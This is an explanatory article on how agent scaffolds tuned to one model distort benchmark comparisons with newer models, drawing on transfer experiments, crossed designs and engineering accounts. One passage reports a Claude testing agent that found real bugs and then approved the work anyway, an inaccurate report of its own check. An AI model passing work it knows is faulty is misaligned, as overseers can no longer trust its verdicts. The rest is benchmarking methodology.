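# Comparing AI models fairly when the scaffold was tuned on one of them

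## What is being compared when a model is updated

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it act. On its own, the model takes in text, produces text and stops. The scaffold sends it a task, carries out the commands it writes (such as opening a file, running a program or searching for a phrase), shows it the result and calls it again until the task is over. Engineers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading method, and usually publish the result as one percentage next to the model's name.

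Comparing a new version of a model with the old one by rerunning a benchmark in the existing scaffold can mislead badly if engineers have spent months adjusting that scaffold to the old model. The new model then runs with instructions and tools that suit its predecessor, so a real improvement may show up as no change or even a decline. Conversely, a developer who releases a new model and a new scaffold on the same day may credit the model with improvements that came from the scaffold.

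"Scaffold" and "harness" have no settled definitions. The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives a narrow usage, in which "scaffolding" means the model's instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" means the code that runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses both words for the whole system that enables a model to act as an agent. This broad sense is the useful one for comparing scores. An evaluation harness is a separate program that hands out the benchmark tasks, records the attempts and grades them.

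### What a scaffold contains

Six parts matter most when someone compares two models:

- The agent loop is the code that calls the model, carries out the action it proposes and calls it again with the result.
- The system prompt holds the standing instructions that the model receives before the task, for instance to run the tests before finishing.
- Tool definitions give the name of each available action, a description of it and the exact format in which the model must request it.
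- Context handling determines what the model sees at each step. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens (word fragments) per call, so in a long run the scaffold has to shorten or drop something.
- Token limits cap how much the model may read and write, and most scaffolds or benchmarks also limit time or the number of turns. These caps are easy to overlook. When Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, compared several scaffolds, they had to raise the limits of one of them, the open-source OpenHands, because its defaults for their type of connection cut off output at 16,000 tokens.
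- The stopping rule ends the run. It may apply when the model sends a final message, when a limit runs out, or when the software detects the same failing action several times in a row.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the scaffold slightly differently. It adds a store for files and notes, and a layer that checks and constrains actions through tests and permissions.

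### One task from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a small job in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project.

1. Codex assembles the first prompt. It contains instructions written for the particular model, the tool definitions (among them a tool for running shell commands and one for keeping a plan), a note on which folders the agent may change, the current folder, and finally the user's request.
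2. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, in this case a command to print the README.
3. Codex runs the command and adds both the call and its output to the end of the prompt.
4. Codex calls the model again with the longer prompt. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times within a single request.
5. If the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the conversation so far with a much shorter stand-in, a step known as compaction.
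6. The turn ends when the model sends a message to the user in place of another tool call, for example to report that it has added the diagram.

On a benchmark, a grader would then inspect the result. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when there is no reservation in the database. Models also vary from run to run, so testers make several attempts, or trials, at each task.

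An engineer could have designed almost every step in this list differently. Another scaffold might print only the first part of a long file, compact the conversation earlier, or require a test before it accepts the final message. Such differences might well change the score, even with the same model.

### Why the score belongs to a pair

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, puts this in a compact form. A scaffold h consists of three procedures: one selects what the model sees, one carries out the model's response and updates the state of the task, and one determines whether the run is over. The agent is the pair (m, h) of a model and a scaffold. Running the pair on a task x produces a trajectory τ, the full record of what happened, and the grader turns the trajectory into a score between 0 and 1:

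Y = Rₓ(τ)

A benchmark result is an average of such scores, S(m, h). The formula does not define a score S(m) for the model alone. Someone could average a model's results over many scaffolds, but the average would depend on which scaffolds they chose and how they weighted them. Nor can the scaffold be removed altogether, because something has to execute the model's actions. In *JoMoHa* (2026), which trains a model and its scaffold together, even the "no-harness" condition keeps a basic program for that purpose.

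A scaffold can distort a comparison between models when it helps one more than another, and ordinary engineering practice tends to produce this uneven benefit. If a good scaffold added the same number of points to every model, the gaps between their scores would stay the same, and the scaffold would matter little for comparing them.

Co-tuning is the practice of repeatedly adjusting a scaffold based on one model's results. An engineer runs the current model on some tasks, reads the failures, rewrites an instruction or a tool description, runs the tasks again and keeps the change if the score goes up. No step in this cycle checks whether the change would help a different model. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) of Google write that developers new to this work often see a composite benchmark score move by a few points without knowing why. A change kept this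 way might fix a general fault, or it might compensate for a quirk of the one model being tested.

Co-tuning is sensible because it improves the product. Hugging Face describes products such as Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Codex as a specific harness on a specific model, "designed and optimized together", and Bolin says Codex ships with separate instruction files for particular models. Anthropic recommends good tests partly because they let a team retune its prompts within days when a new model comes out. However, this tuning causes problems for anyone who later uses the same scaffold to measure models.

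### Three questions behind one number

People who ask whether an update made a model better may want to know any of three things.

People comparing a new model with an old one may want to know whether the new model does better under the same conditions. A researcher tracking progress over several years, for example, wants as little as possible to change apart from the model.

Evaluators may want to know how well the new model can perform with a scaffold that suits it. This matters when they are assessing a dangerous capability, because a poor result in an unsuitable scaffold is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out what a model can do.

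Or they may want to know whether the deployed product is better. A company deciding on an upgrade cares about the agent its customers will use, including whatever scaffold comes with it.

Official guidance treats these aims separately. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, gives separate advice on comparability across models, on capability elicitation and on external validity, meaning how far test conditions match real use. It requires identical grading in every case. It is more flexible about prompts and settings, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. The document covers simpler tests than agent benchmarks, though it says its practices also apply to many agent benchmarks.

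*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers treat the same score as a fact about a model, about the field's progress and about a deployable agent, and that only the last reading is well defined. That criticism is fair for published scores with no named scaffold. But "B beats A in this scaffold" is a definite claim once a tester names the scaffold and holds it fixed, and Zhang and colleagues endorse that kind of test.

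### An invented update

Suppose a developer replaces model A with model B. There are three scaffolds: a reference scaffold R that nobody tuned on either model, a scaffold a that engineers tuned on A, and a scaffold b that they tuned on B. Suppose also that the testers ran enough trials for chance to play no part. The scores, in percent of tasks solved, are:

| | Scaffold R | Scaffold a | Scaffold b |
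|---|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 50 | 60 | 52 |
| New model B | 56 | 54 | 70 |

The same update now supports four different headlines.

| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent change | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models on a | 54 − 60 | −6 points | A team that swaps B into its existing product |
| Both models on R | 56 − 50 | +6 points | A tester with one neutral scaffold |
| Each model on its best scaffold | 70 − 60 | +10 points | A tester who tunes for both |
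| A on R, B on b | 70 − 50 | +20 points | A reader who sets a launch figure beside an old leaderboard entry |

All the arithmetic is correct. The 6-point gain on R bears on the same-conditions question, and the 10-point gain bears on how well the models can perform, at least among the scaffolds tried. For the product question, the result depends on which scaffold the company uses with B. It gains 10 points if it switches to b and loses 6 if it keeps a.

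Holding the scaffold fixed does not by itself make a comparison neutral. The team that tests both models on scaffold a also keeps everything the same, and it finds a loss. Testing both on scaffold b would show a gain of 18 points. The reason to use scaffold R is that neither model shaped it, though it may still happen to suit one of them.

The 20-point headline gain is the worst of the four because it changes both the model and the scaffold, and the gain can't be divided cleanly between them. Starting from A on R, switching to model B first raises the score by 6 points, and moving B to scaffold b then adds 14. If the scaffold changes first, A gains only 2 points, and switching to B then adds 18. The model's share is therefore 6 or 18 points, depending on which change comes first.

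### Measuring the misfit

The quantity behind these disagreements is the model–scaffold interaction, the part of a score difference that exists because a scaffold helps one model more than another. For two models and two scaffolds it is:

Interaction = [S(B, b) − S(B, a)] − [S(A, b) − S(A, a)]

= (70 − 54) − (52 − 60)

= 16 − (−8) = 24 points

Moving from a to b raises B's score by 16 points and lowers A's by 8, so the interaction is 24 points. If the move changed both models' scores equally, the interaction would be zero and the choice between a and b would not affect the comparison. The same 24 points separate the update's apparent effects on a and b, since it looks like a 6-point loss on a and an 18-point gain on b.

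Some studies report the interaction on another scale. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests models across seven scaffolds, calculates a residual for each pairing by subtracting the model's average and the scaffold's average from the score and adding back the overall average. In the example, A averages 56 over the two tuned scaffolds, scaffold a averages 57 over the two models, and the overall average is 59. The residual for A on a is therefore 60 − 56 − 57 + 59, or 6 points. With two models and two scaffolds, each residual is a quarter of the interaction in size, so readers need to know whether a study reports the residual or the interaction.

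Zhang and colleagues split the variance of scores into a model part, a scaffold part and an interaction part. For the four scores on a and b, the total variance is 49, of which the model accounts for 9, the scaffold for 4 and the interaction for 36. Almost three quarters of the variance comes from which model is paired with which scaffold. Real scores also vary between repeated runs of the same pair, and *MedicalHarness* lists this fourth part separately.

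A large interaction shows that the fit differs, but not why: scaffold a might be unusually good for A or unusually bad for B. The reference scaffold R helps to tell these apart. A scores 10 points higher with scaffold a than with R, while B scores 2 points lower, so most of the distortion on a comes from the old model's gain. An interaction also doesn't prove co-tuning. The same formula gives 38 points for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in two off-the-shelf scaffolds that Li and colleagues tested, though *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found in its tests that changing the scaffold altered about as many task outcomes as running the agent again.

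### Three ways to compare

A tester can run every model in one fixed reference scaffold, which Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says is usually enough for comparing models. A tester can instead look for the best scaffold for each model within a stated tuning budget (the attempts, engineering time, computing power and practice tasks allowed), though Epoch AI warns that this risks tuning to the benchmark itself. A third option is to do both and publish the results side by side, which takes more work but lets readers see how much the conclusion about the update depends on the scaffold.

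## How a scaffold comes to fit one model and misfit the next

The example above used invented scores, but real scaffolds produce the same kind of interaction in at least five ways. In four, engineers fit the scaffold to a model by selecting edits, building workarounds, writing instructions or setting limits. In the fifth, a developer trains the model inside a particular scaffold, and the model comes to suit it. One scaffold can combine several of these, and they do not all shift a comparison in the same direction.

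### Keeping the edits that raise the score

Because co-tuning keeps any edit that raises the current model's score, edits that only suit that model's habits stay in alongside general repairs.

Suppose each edit has a general effect, which every model gets, and an extra effect that only model A gets. An engineer tests four edits on A, with these results in points:

| Edit | General effect | Extra effect on A | Total for A | Decision | Effect on model B |
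|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | Keep | +2 |
| 2 | 0 | +3 | +3 | Keep | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | +1 | Keep | −1 |
| 4 | +2 | −3 | −1 | Discard | +2, never received |

If the effects add up, the three edits that were kept raise A's score by 6 points and B's by 1, which shifts the comparison 5 points in A's favour. Edit 3 makes the scaffold worse for B. Edit 4 would have helped B, but nothing in the finished scaffold shows that it was tried.

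An engineer at Anthropic describes this loop in an undated post about a system in which one Claude agent builds an application and another tests it. The testing agent would find real bugs and then approve the work anyway. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong, rewrote its prompt and ran it again. It took several rounds of corrections, each addressing a fault of one particular model, before the grading seemed reasonable.

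In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at AWS AI Labs (2026) ran 38 models in their own scaffold and found a prompt edit that clearly helped one family of models and harmed others. With Claude models, a numerical target such as "make 50+ tool calls" moved the agent from long reasoning towards running commands and checking results, so a team that looked only at Claude's results would have kept the target. Under the same prompt, Gemini and Grok runs frequently issued empty tool calls until they reached the target. A vaguer instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better for those models.

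*Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, a companion Amazon Science article by the same group, reports that many optimisations fail to transfer between models, and that gains on one version often shrink, vanish or turn into losses on newer ones. The article gives no figures for this general claim, so the tool-call target is better evidence.

Some teams now automate scaffold tuning. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one language model read another's failed runs and rewrote that model's scaffold over several rounds. Ten scaffolds produced this way gave an average gain close to zero on new models, although one helped a good deal. That scaffold included a dedicated tool for editing files. The new model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had been writing its edits through shell commands, and on eight tasks a quoting error stopped the edit before it reached the file. With the editing tool,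 all eight edits went through and the agent solved the tasks. Another scaffold, made up of fixes for the first model's habits, brought no benefit.

Wang and colleagues infer that a repair transfers to other models if it fixes an error common to many models, but not if it fixes one model's quirk. They compared only a few scaffolds closely, but the inference fits the table above, where edit 1 helps both models and edit 2 helps only A. A scaffold tuned on one model can still help others. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a scaffold evolved on GPT-5.4 raised scores in all five other model settings tested.

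Engineers keep the scaffold changes that help the model they are testing, which tends to make a new model's improvement look smaller than it is. The clearest sign in a transcript is an instruction that the new model follows to the letter without helping the task, like the empty tool calls.

### Workarounds for a weakness that disappears

Engineers add some parts of a scaffold because the current model does something badly. Anthropic's accounts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe the best-documented case. As a long session approached the model's token limit, Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up the work too early, which the engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not fix this, so they built context resets, in which the scaffold cleared the whole conversation and started a fresh agent from a handoff note with the state of the work and the next steps. Each reset used tokens and time, and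 the fresh agent could use only what the note contained.

Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, which made the resets "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). The engineers dropped them and let one session run through the whole build with compaction alone.

With Opus 4.6, the engineer from the undated post removed more of the scaffold, this time one part at a time. An earlier attempt to remove many parts at once had failed to match the original results and had left it unclear which parts mattered. The scaffold had split each build into sprints of one feature each, and the testing agent had graded every sprint. The engineer removed the sprints and moved the testing to the end of the run. On one project, a browser-based music program, the building agent then worked coherently for over two hours. The engineer kept the planning agent because the application had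 fewer features without it.

Anthropic says that stale parts of a scaffold can hold a model back, but neither account gives scores for Opus 4.5 with and without the resets. The evidence for removing the sprints is one engineer's judgement of a few applications. These accounts show that the need for a workaround can disappear within one model generation, but not how much a leftover workaround lowers performance.

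A workaround can distort a comparison even if it doesn't hurt the new model. Suppose resets raise the old model's score from 40% to 55% and leave the new model's at 60%. The new model then leads by 20 points without resets but only 5 with them. It has improved because it can finish long tasks without help, but the scaffold was already giving the old model that help. A company that plans to keep the resets should expect a gain of 5 points, but a researcher who wants to know what changed in the model would miss most of the improvement by testing only with resets.

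Tuning on a weak model can also keep useful parts out of a scaffold. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% no matter how large a compaction budget Anthropic gave it. In the same setup, larger budgets raised Opus 4.5 to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84%. An engineer who tuned on Sonnet 4.5 alone would have had no reason to increase the budget, and the later models would have scored well below what they could reach.

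Like Anthropic, AWS reports that orchestration it had built to guide earlier models was hindering newer ones.

In transcripts, a leftover workaround shows up as an intervention for a problem the agent isn't having. For instance, a reset interrupts an agent that was working normally, and the new agent probably spends its first turns reopening files the old one had already read. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found a subtler sign by having a language model label each turn of many runs by phase of work. A planning step kept the weakest model going long enough to attempt an edit, but it reduced the checking that stronger models did after an edit. Anyone looking for leftover workarounds should therefore compare what the agent does after its last change, as well as whether it follows the plan.

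### Instructions that become a burden

System prompts tend to grow because adding a rule is a quick way to respond to a bad run. In July 2026 Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations.

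One of the deleted passages instructed the model to write no comments in code by default, to keep any comment to one short line, and to create no planning documents unless the user asked. This was wrong for some requests, since complicated code may need a longer explanation, but Anthropic accepted that because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule. The replacement instruction is to write code "that reads like the surrounding code", with a similar density of comments.

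Anthropic made other deletions for the same reason. Earlier Claude models sometimes needed instructions repeated, so the prompt repeated parts of the tool descriptions. Anthropic had also supplied examples of how to use each tool, but found that with the newest models these made the agent try a narrower range of things.

Anthropic measured no loss in the new models' scores when it removed the text, but it doesn't report that the scores rose. The old prompt may have done little harm beyond using tokens, at least on those evaluations, which may not have graded things like comments at all. The company's own transcripts are stronger evidence of harm. A single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The models usually worked out what the user wanted, but they needed extra reasoning to decide which instruction applied.

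OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 similarly recommends treating it as a new model family to tune for and starting from a fresh baseline. Developers are advised to begin with the smallest prompt that still does what the product requires, then adjust the amount of reasoning, the length of answers, the tool descriptions and the output format on representative examples. OpenAI says that older prompts often dictate the process step by step because earlier models needed help to stay on track, and that with GPT-5.5 those steps can add noise, narrow the search for a solution or make the answers mechanical. The guide gives no scores to support this.

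Better instruction-following may make the problem worse. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 applies prompts literally and thoroughly, so a badly worded rule that an earlier model only partly followed could now take full effect. More reasoning may not help, because according to the guide it can lead to overthinking and unnecessary searches when instructions conflict or stopping rules are vague.

The same guide lists defaults that changed with the model. Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, now defaults to medium, and images keep more of their detail by default. A scaffold that leaves these settings blank therefore runs differently after the swap, even if its code is unchanged.

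A prompt written for the older model generally puts the newer one at a disadvantage, but a prompt written for the newer model can bias the result the other way. If a tester runs both models on the trimmed Claude Code prompt, the older model loses rules it still needed, and the newer model's improvement looks larger than it would if each had a suitable prompt. When a prompt is overloaded with rules, the transcripts are likely to show the agent reasoning about which rule takes priority and performing steps the task didn't call for because the prompt lists them.

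### Models trained inside particular tools

A model can also come to fit a scaffold through training. If a developer runs the model inside one scaffold and rewards the runs that succeed, the model may learn that scaffold's conventions along with the general skill.

In July 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher described a possible case in *Better Models*, involving a coding scaffold called Pi. Pi's edit tool accepts a list of replacements, each with the old text and the new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields the tool does not have, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase". Pi rejected these calls and prompted the model to retry. Older Claude models did not make this error. In the rejected calls Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last character.

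The fault appeared in longer sessions, after the agent had read files and diagnosed a problem. A simple request to edit a file never triggered it, and Ronacher could reproduce it only with another user's transcripts. When he continued that user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's attempts failed. Removing the earlier reasoning from the conversation halved the failure rate. Strict mode, which forces tool calls to match the format in the tool definition, eliminated the failures in his runs.

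Ronacher's explanation is a hypothesis, and he presents it as one:

- Anthropic probably trained its recent models in Claude Code or something very similar.
- Claude Code's edit tool takes one old string, one new string and an optional extra setting. Its software also discards unknown fields and repairs many malformed calls.
- A call with a stray field would therefore still have completed the task and earned its reward, so training would have done little to discourage the habit.
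- In Pi's format the optional setting has no learned name, so the model produces a different plausible one each time.

The variety of invented names fits this account, and so does the code Ronacher inspected in Claude Code. The success of strict mode isn't evidence either way, because strict mode would suppress the extra fields whatever their cause. Ronacher also points out that the errors come after a long passage of text inside a nested list, where it is hard to get a format right, but that alone would not explain why the older models managed it. Anthropic's training setup is not public, so the hypothesis remains untested.

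Experiments on open models show a link between training and brittleness more directly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, worked with Qwen3 models on tasks that require an agent to build and submit a machine-learning system. Their main method, SandMLE, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives rewards. As a baseline they fine-tuned the same models to imitate runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 tasks. They then tested the models in other scaffolds and recorded how often each agent handed in a valid submission:

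| Qwen3-30B version | Valid submissions in MLE-Agent | Valid submissions in AIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.0% | 59.7% |
| Fine-tuned on recorded runs | 17.7% | 66.1% |
| Trained with SandMLE | 83.9% | 77.4% |

Only the imitation baseline broke down, and only in MLE-Agent, where a tester would conclude that fine-tuning had ruined the model. In AIDE, the tester would see a small improvement. The SandMLE version did not break down in either scaffold, although it too was trained in only one. It also trained on 848 synthetic tasks, compared with 60 for the baseline, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning was the reason for the difference.

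Smaller mismatches are common among commercial models. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT models edit files best with a patch command in a particular format, while Grok-4.20 did better with separate tools for viewing and editing than with one combined tool. Line numbers in the file display helped most models, but Grok used the viewing tool more effectively without them. The researchers attribute these differences to training. Some developers say they have avoided the problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims that the model's abilities carry over well across eight scaffold configurations, though this is the company's report on its own product.

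The direction of the bias depends on which scaffold the test uses. Stray fields in a tool call do little harm in Claude Code, which discards them, but they cause retries in Pi. A developer's native scaffold can therefore favour its newest model, and an outside scaffold can make an improved model look worse, even if nobody tuned that scaffold on the old model. The misfit typically shows up as a tool call with the right content in the wrong form, followed by a validation error and another attempt. Names borrowed from another scaffold's tools are also a sign of it.

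### Limits set for a less wordy model

Developers rarely notice caps on tokens, turns and time while the current model stays under them. A successor that writes longer notes or reasons for longer may reach them. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) describes a scaffold that fed the agent's entire notes back to it at every turn. The scaffold suited the terse model used to design it, but with a wordier model it gave no output on 65 to 99 of 372 tasks.

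A modest difference in style can have such an abrupt effect because repeated text accumulates. Suppose an agent adds *s* tokens to its notes on each turn, and the scaffold appends a fresh copy of all the notes to the conversation every time. After *n* turns the copies take up

*s* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 tokens.

With 100 tokens per turn, 50 turns use 127,500 tokens. With 200 tokens per turn, they use 255,000. If the model can take in 200,000 tokens, the terser agent finishes and the wordier one fails before the end, however good its work was until then.

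Time limits have a similar effect, which also depends on the service that runs the model. Gupta and colleagues tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, with and without its limits on memory and agent time. Removing the limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10%. Amazon Science names five tasks on which agents often ran out of time under the limits but did well without them. Five tasks out of 89 account for 5.6 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores. Slow responses from the provider's servers also count against the time limit, so a new model on an overloaded service can score worse for reasons unrelated to its ability.

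The researchers tried to save time by letting agents send several commands in one turn. This helped Gemini and Grok, but with Claude models the extra reasoning needed to plan a batch tended to cancel out the time saved. A feature that looks like a neutral fix for a time limit can therefore create a new difference in how well the scaffold suits each model.

A tight limit counts against whichever model uses more of the limited resource, which may be the older one. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 reaches strong results with fewer reasoning tokens than earlier models, so a low token cap could hurt its predecessors more and exaggerate the improvement. This bias is the easiest of the five to spot because the run ends exactly at a limit, often with an empty answer, a message cut off or a command still running.

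### Misfit and incompatibility

Most of these mechanisms only make a model perform worse, but sometimes a mismatch stops it from working at all. Its score then contains almost no information about its ability.

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model's developers had fine-tuned it on runs recorded in the OpenHands scaffold and reported that it solved 52.6% of the tasks there. Thangarajah and colleagues measured 44.2% in Claude Code. This is a misfit, because the agent still read files, made edits and solved many of the tasks, but fewer than before. In OpenCode, the score was 8.4% because the scaffold could not read the format of the model's tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. The 8.4% is therefore not evidence that the model had lost the ability to repair code.

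The size of the drop doesn't reliably show whether a tester has an incompatibility or a misfit. An incompatibility that appears only on long tasks may lower an average by a few points, while a bad misfit may lower it by twenty. The transcripts are a better guide. If the scaffold never executes the agent's actions, or the provider rejects the request before the model has produced anything, the fault is in the connection between the scaffold and the model. The Pi case falls in between, because the calls fail outright but the agent can try again, so it usually wastes a few turns.

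Thangarajah and colleagues also found two models whose requests to Claude Code failed completely, because the context length set in fine-tuning conflicted with a limit built into the scaffold. After they rescaled the context length, Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 scored 50.8% in Claude Code, almost the same as the 50.5% its developers had reported in OpenHands, which indicated a good fit. SERA-32B scored 33.4%, against a reported 54.2%, which indicated a serious misfit. The context length conflict had hidden this difference between the two models.

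## How much the fit changes scores and rankings

Transcripts and engineers' accounts show that a scaffold can suit one model better than another, but they rarely show by how much. Two kinds of experiment can measure the difference. In a transfer test, researchers tune a scaffold on one model and then run it unchanged on another, which measures co-tuning directly. In a crossed design, they run several models in each of several existing scaffolds, which measures the model–scaffold interaction, whatever its cause.

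### Scaffolds tuned on one model and run on another

The transfer test in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* comes closest to the case of a team that updates its model and keeps its scaffold. A coding agent read the failures of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a set of practice tasks, edited the scaffold, ran the tasks again and repeated this for 10 or 20 rounds. The researchers tried this plain loop and a version in which the agent also wrote down what it expected each edit to do and corrected these beliefs after seeing the result. They then replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with gpt-5.6-luna, a model from another provider, without changing the scaffolds.

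The swap was tested on two benchmarks, GAIA and AppWorld. GAIA consists of general questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. The scores below, in percent, come from 99 GAIA tasks and 372 AppWorld tasks that were not used for tuning.

| Benchmark and model | Starting scaffold | Plain loop | Loop with written beliefs |
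|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.3 | 34.3 | 49.5 |
| GAIA, gpt-5.6-luna, high effort | 58.6 | 47.5 | 65.7 |
| GAIA, gpt-5.6-luna, medium effort | 55.6 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| GAIA, gpt-5.6-luna, low effort | 44.4 | 46.5 | 48.5 |
| AppWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.4 | 76.6 | 79.6 |
| AppWorld, gpt-5.6-luna, high effort | 55.6 | 68.5 | 51.6 |
| AppWorld, gpt-5.6-luna, medium effort | 50.0 | 60.8 | 52.4 |
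| AppWorld, gpt-5.6-luna, low effort | 43.8 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

On GAIA at high reasoning effort, the plain loop's scaffold raised the old model's score by 6.0 points and lowered the new model's by 11.1, as one would expect of a co-tuned scaffold. Overfitting to the practice tasks can't explain the difference, because both figures come from the same unseen tasks. In the transcripts, the new model searched for longer and overwrote answers it had found earlier, but the researchers did not test whether this caused the drop.

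A tester who judged the swap in this scaffold would have seen an improvement of 13.2 points, compared with 30.3 in the starting scaffold. The other tuned scaffold would have shown 16.2 points, even though it helped both models. Either way, tuning on the old model hides about half of the improvement. (The exact sizes are uncertain, because the researchers also capped the agent at 30 turns when they ran the new model on GAIA.)

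On AppWorld, by contrast, the plain loop's scaffold helped the new model more, even though it was tuned on the old one. It raised the old model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 7.2 points and the new one, gpt-5.6-luna, by 10.0 to 12.9. At high effort, the new model trailed the old by 13.8 points in the starting scaffold and by 8.1 in the plain loop's scaffold.

The scaffold with written beliefs widened the deficit to 28.0 points, largely because some runs overflowed with notes and returned nothing. On the 273 tasks that all three scaffolds finished, it scored highest, with 70.3% against 59.0% for the starting scaffold. This subset probably favors it a little, since long tasks are the most likely to overflow. Still, it looks as if most of the tuned scaffold suited the new model and one design choice caused the low score.

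Each of these results comes from a single run, and the 11.1-point loss on GAIA amounts to 11 questions. When the same researchers ran one unchanged scaffold four times on 104 database tasks, its score ranged from 46.2% to 57.7%. They left that benchmark out of their main results because it was so noisy, and GAIA may be less so. But chance could account for part of the loss, and the much smaller changes at medium and low effort suggest that it did.

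Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, ran a less noisy test, basing each score on 300 tasks and three runs. They used the GAIA2 benchmark, in which an agent does errands on a simulated smartphone. They tuned GAIA2's default scaffold on Claude Opus 4.6 with three automatic methods. GEPA rewrites only the system prompt. Meta-Harness lets a coding agent edit the scaffold freely. AutoSaddler, their own method, investigates failures in detail and checks promising edits on separate development tasks. They then ran the tuned scaffolds on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model from the same developer.

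| Scaffold | Opus 4.6 | Change from default | Haiku 4.5 | Change from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.0 | – | 30.0 | – |
| GEPA | 54.6 | +1.6 | 31.4 | +1.4 |
| Meta-Harness | 53.2 | +0.2 | 30.2 | +0.2 |
| AutoSaddler | 62.0 | +9.0 | 35.6 | +5.6 |
| AutoSaddler without detailed diagnosis | 57.8 | +4.8 | 29.2 | −0.8 |
| AutoSaddler without checks on separate tasks | 50.6 | −2.4 | 26.9 | −3.1 |

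AutoSaddler's scaffold gained Haiku about 60% as many points as it gained Opus, but both models improved by 17 to 19% relative to their default scores. Opus leads Haiku by 23.0 points in the default scaffold and by 26.4 in the tuned one, so co-tuning exaggerated the difference by 3.4 points. That would matter for two models with close scores, but it matters little for these two. GEPA and Meta-Harness produced almost no gain on Opus, so there was little gain to lose when their scaffolds were moved to Haiku.

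The last two rows come from versions of AutoSaddler with a component removed. Without detailed diagnosis, the method produced a scaffold that helped Opus but made no difference to Haiku, as expected from fitting to one model, although this version's scores varied by 3 to 4 points between runs. Without the checks on separate tasks and the accompanying review, the scaffold was worse than the default on both models because the tuning had overfitted to the practice tasks rather than to the model. A team that gets a poor score after a model swap should check for this kind of overfitting by running the old model on the same unseen tasks before attributing the score to the swap.

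Park and colleagues did not tune a scaffold on Haiku, so their experiment can't show how much Haiku would have gained from that. They also moved from a strong model to a weak one, whereas most updates go the other way. Their test therefore could not detect cases where a stronger model no longer needs help that a weaker one did, as with Anthropic's context resets.

### A frozen scaffold that helped three more models

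*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) gives the clearest case of a scaffold that transfers. It compares two configurations of one coding scaffold. The plain configuration shows the model the whole conversation at every step and stops when the conversation no longer fits in the context window. The managed configuration shortens old tool results as the window fills, interrupts the agent when it repeats a failing command or keeps reading without making an edit, and corrects a few predictable mistakes in commands.

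Lewis chose the settings while working with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then ran three other models with the same settings. All four attempted the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with room for only 20,480 tokens and a time limit of 480 seconds per attempt.

| Model | Solved, plain | Solved, managed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 (used in development) | 43 | 72 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.8 | 32 | 54 | 13.0 |
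| Devstral | 22 | 53 | 18.3 |
| Nemotron | 16 | 25 | 5.3 |

Devstral gained slightly more than the model Lewis had worked with. The managed configuration relieves a shortage of space that any model would face with such a small limit. This fits the earlier finding that repairs for common errors transfer better than fixes for one model's quirks.

The gain depended on that shortage. When Lewis gave Qwen3.6 a window of 262,144 tokens, it solved 102 tasks in the plain configuration and 101 in the managed one. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, the two configurations were also almost equal with a wide window, solving 101 and 99 of 316 tasks. A scaffold can therefore add 17 points under one token limit and nothing under another, with the same model and tasks.

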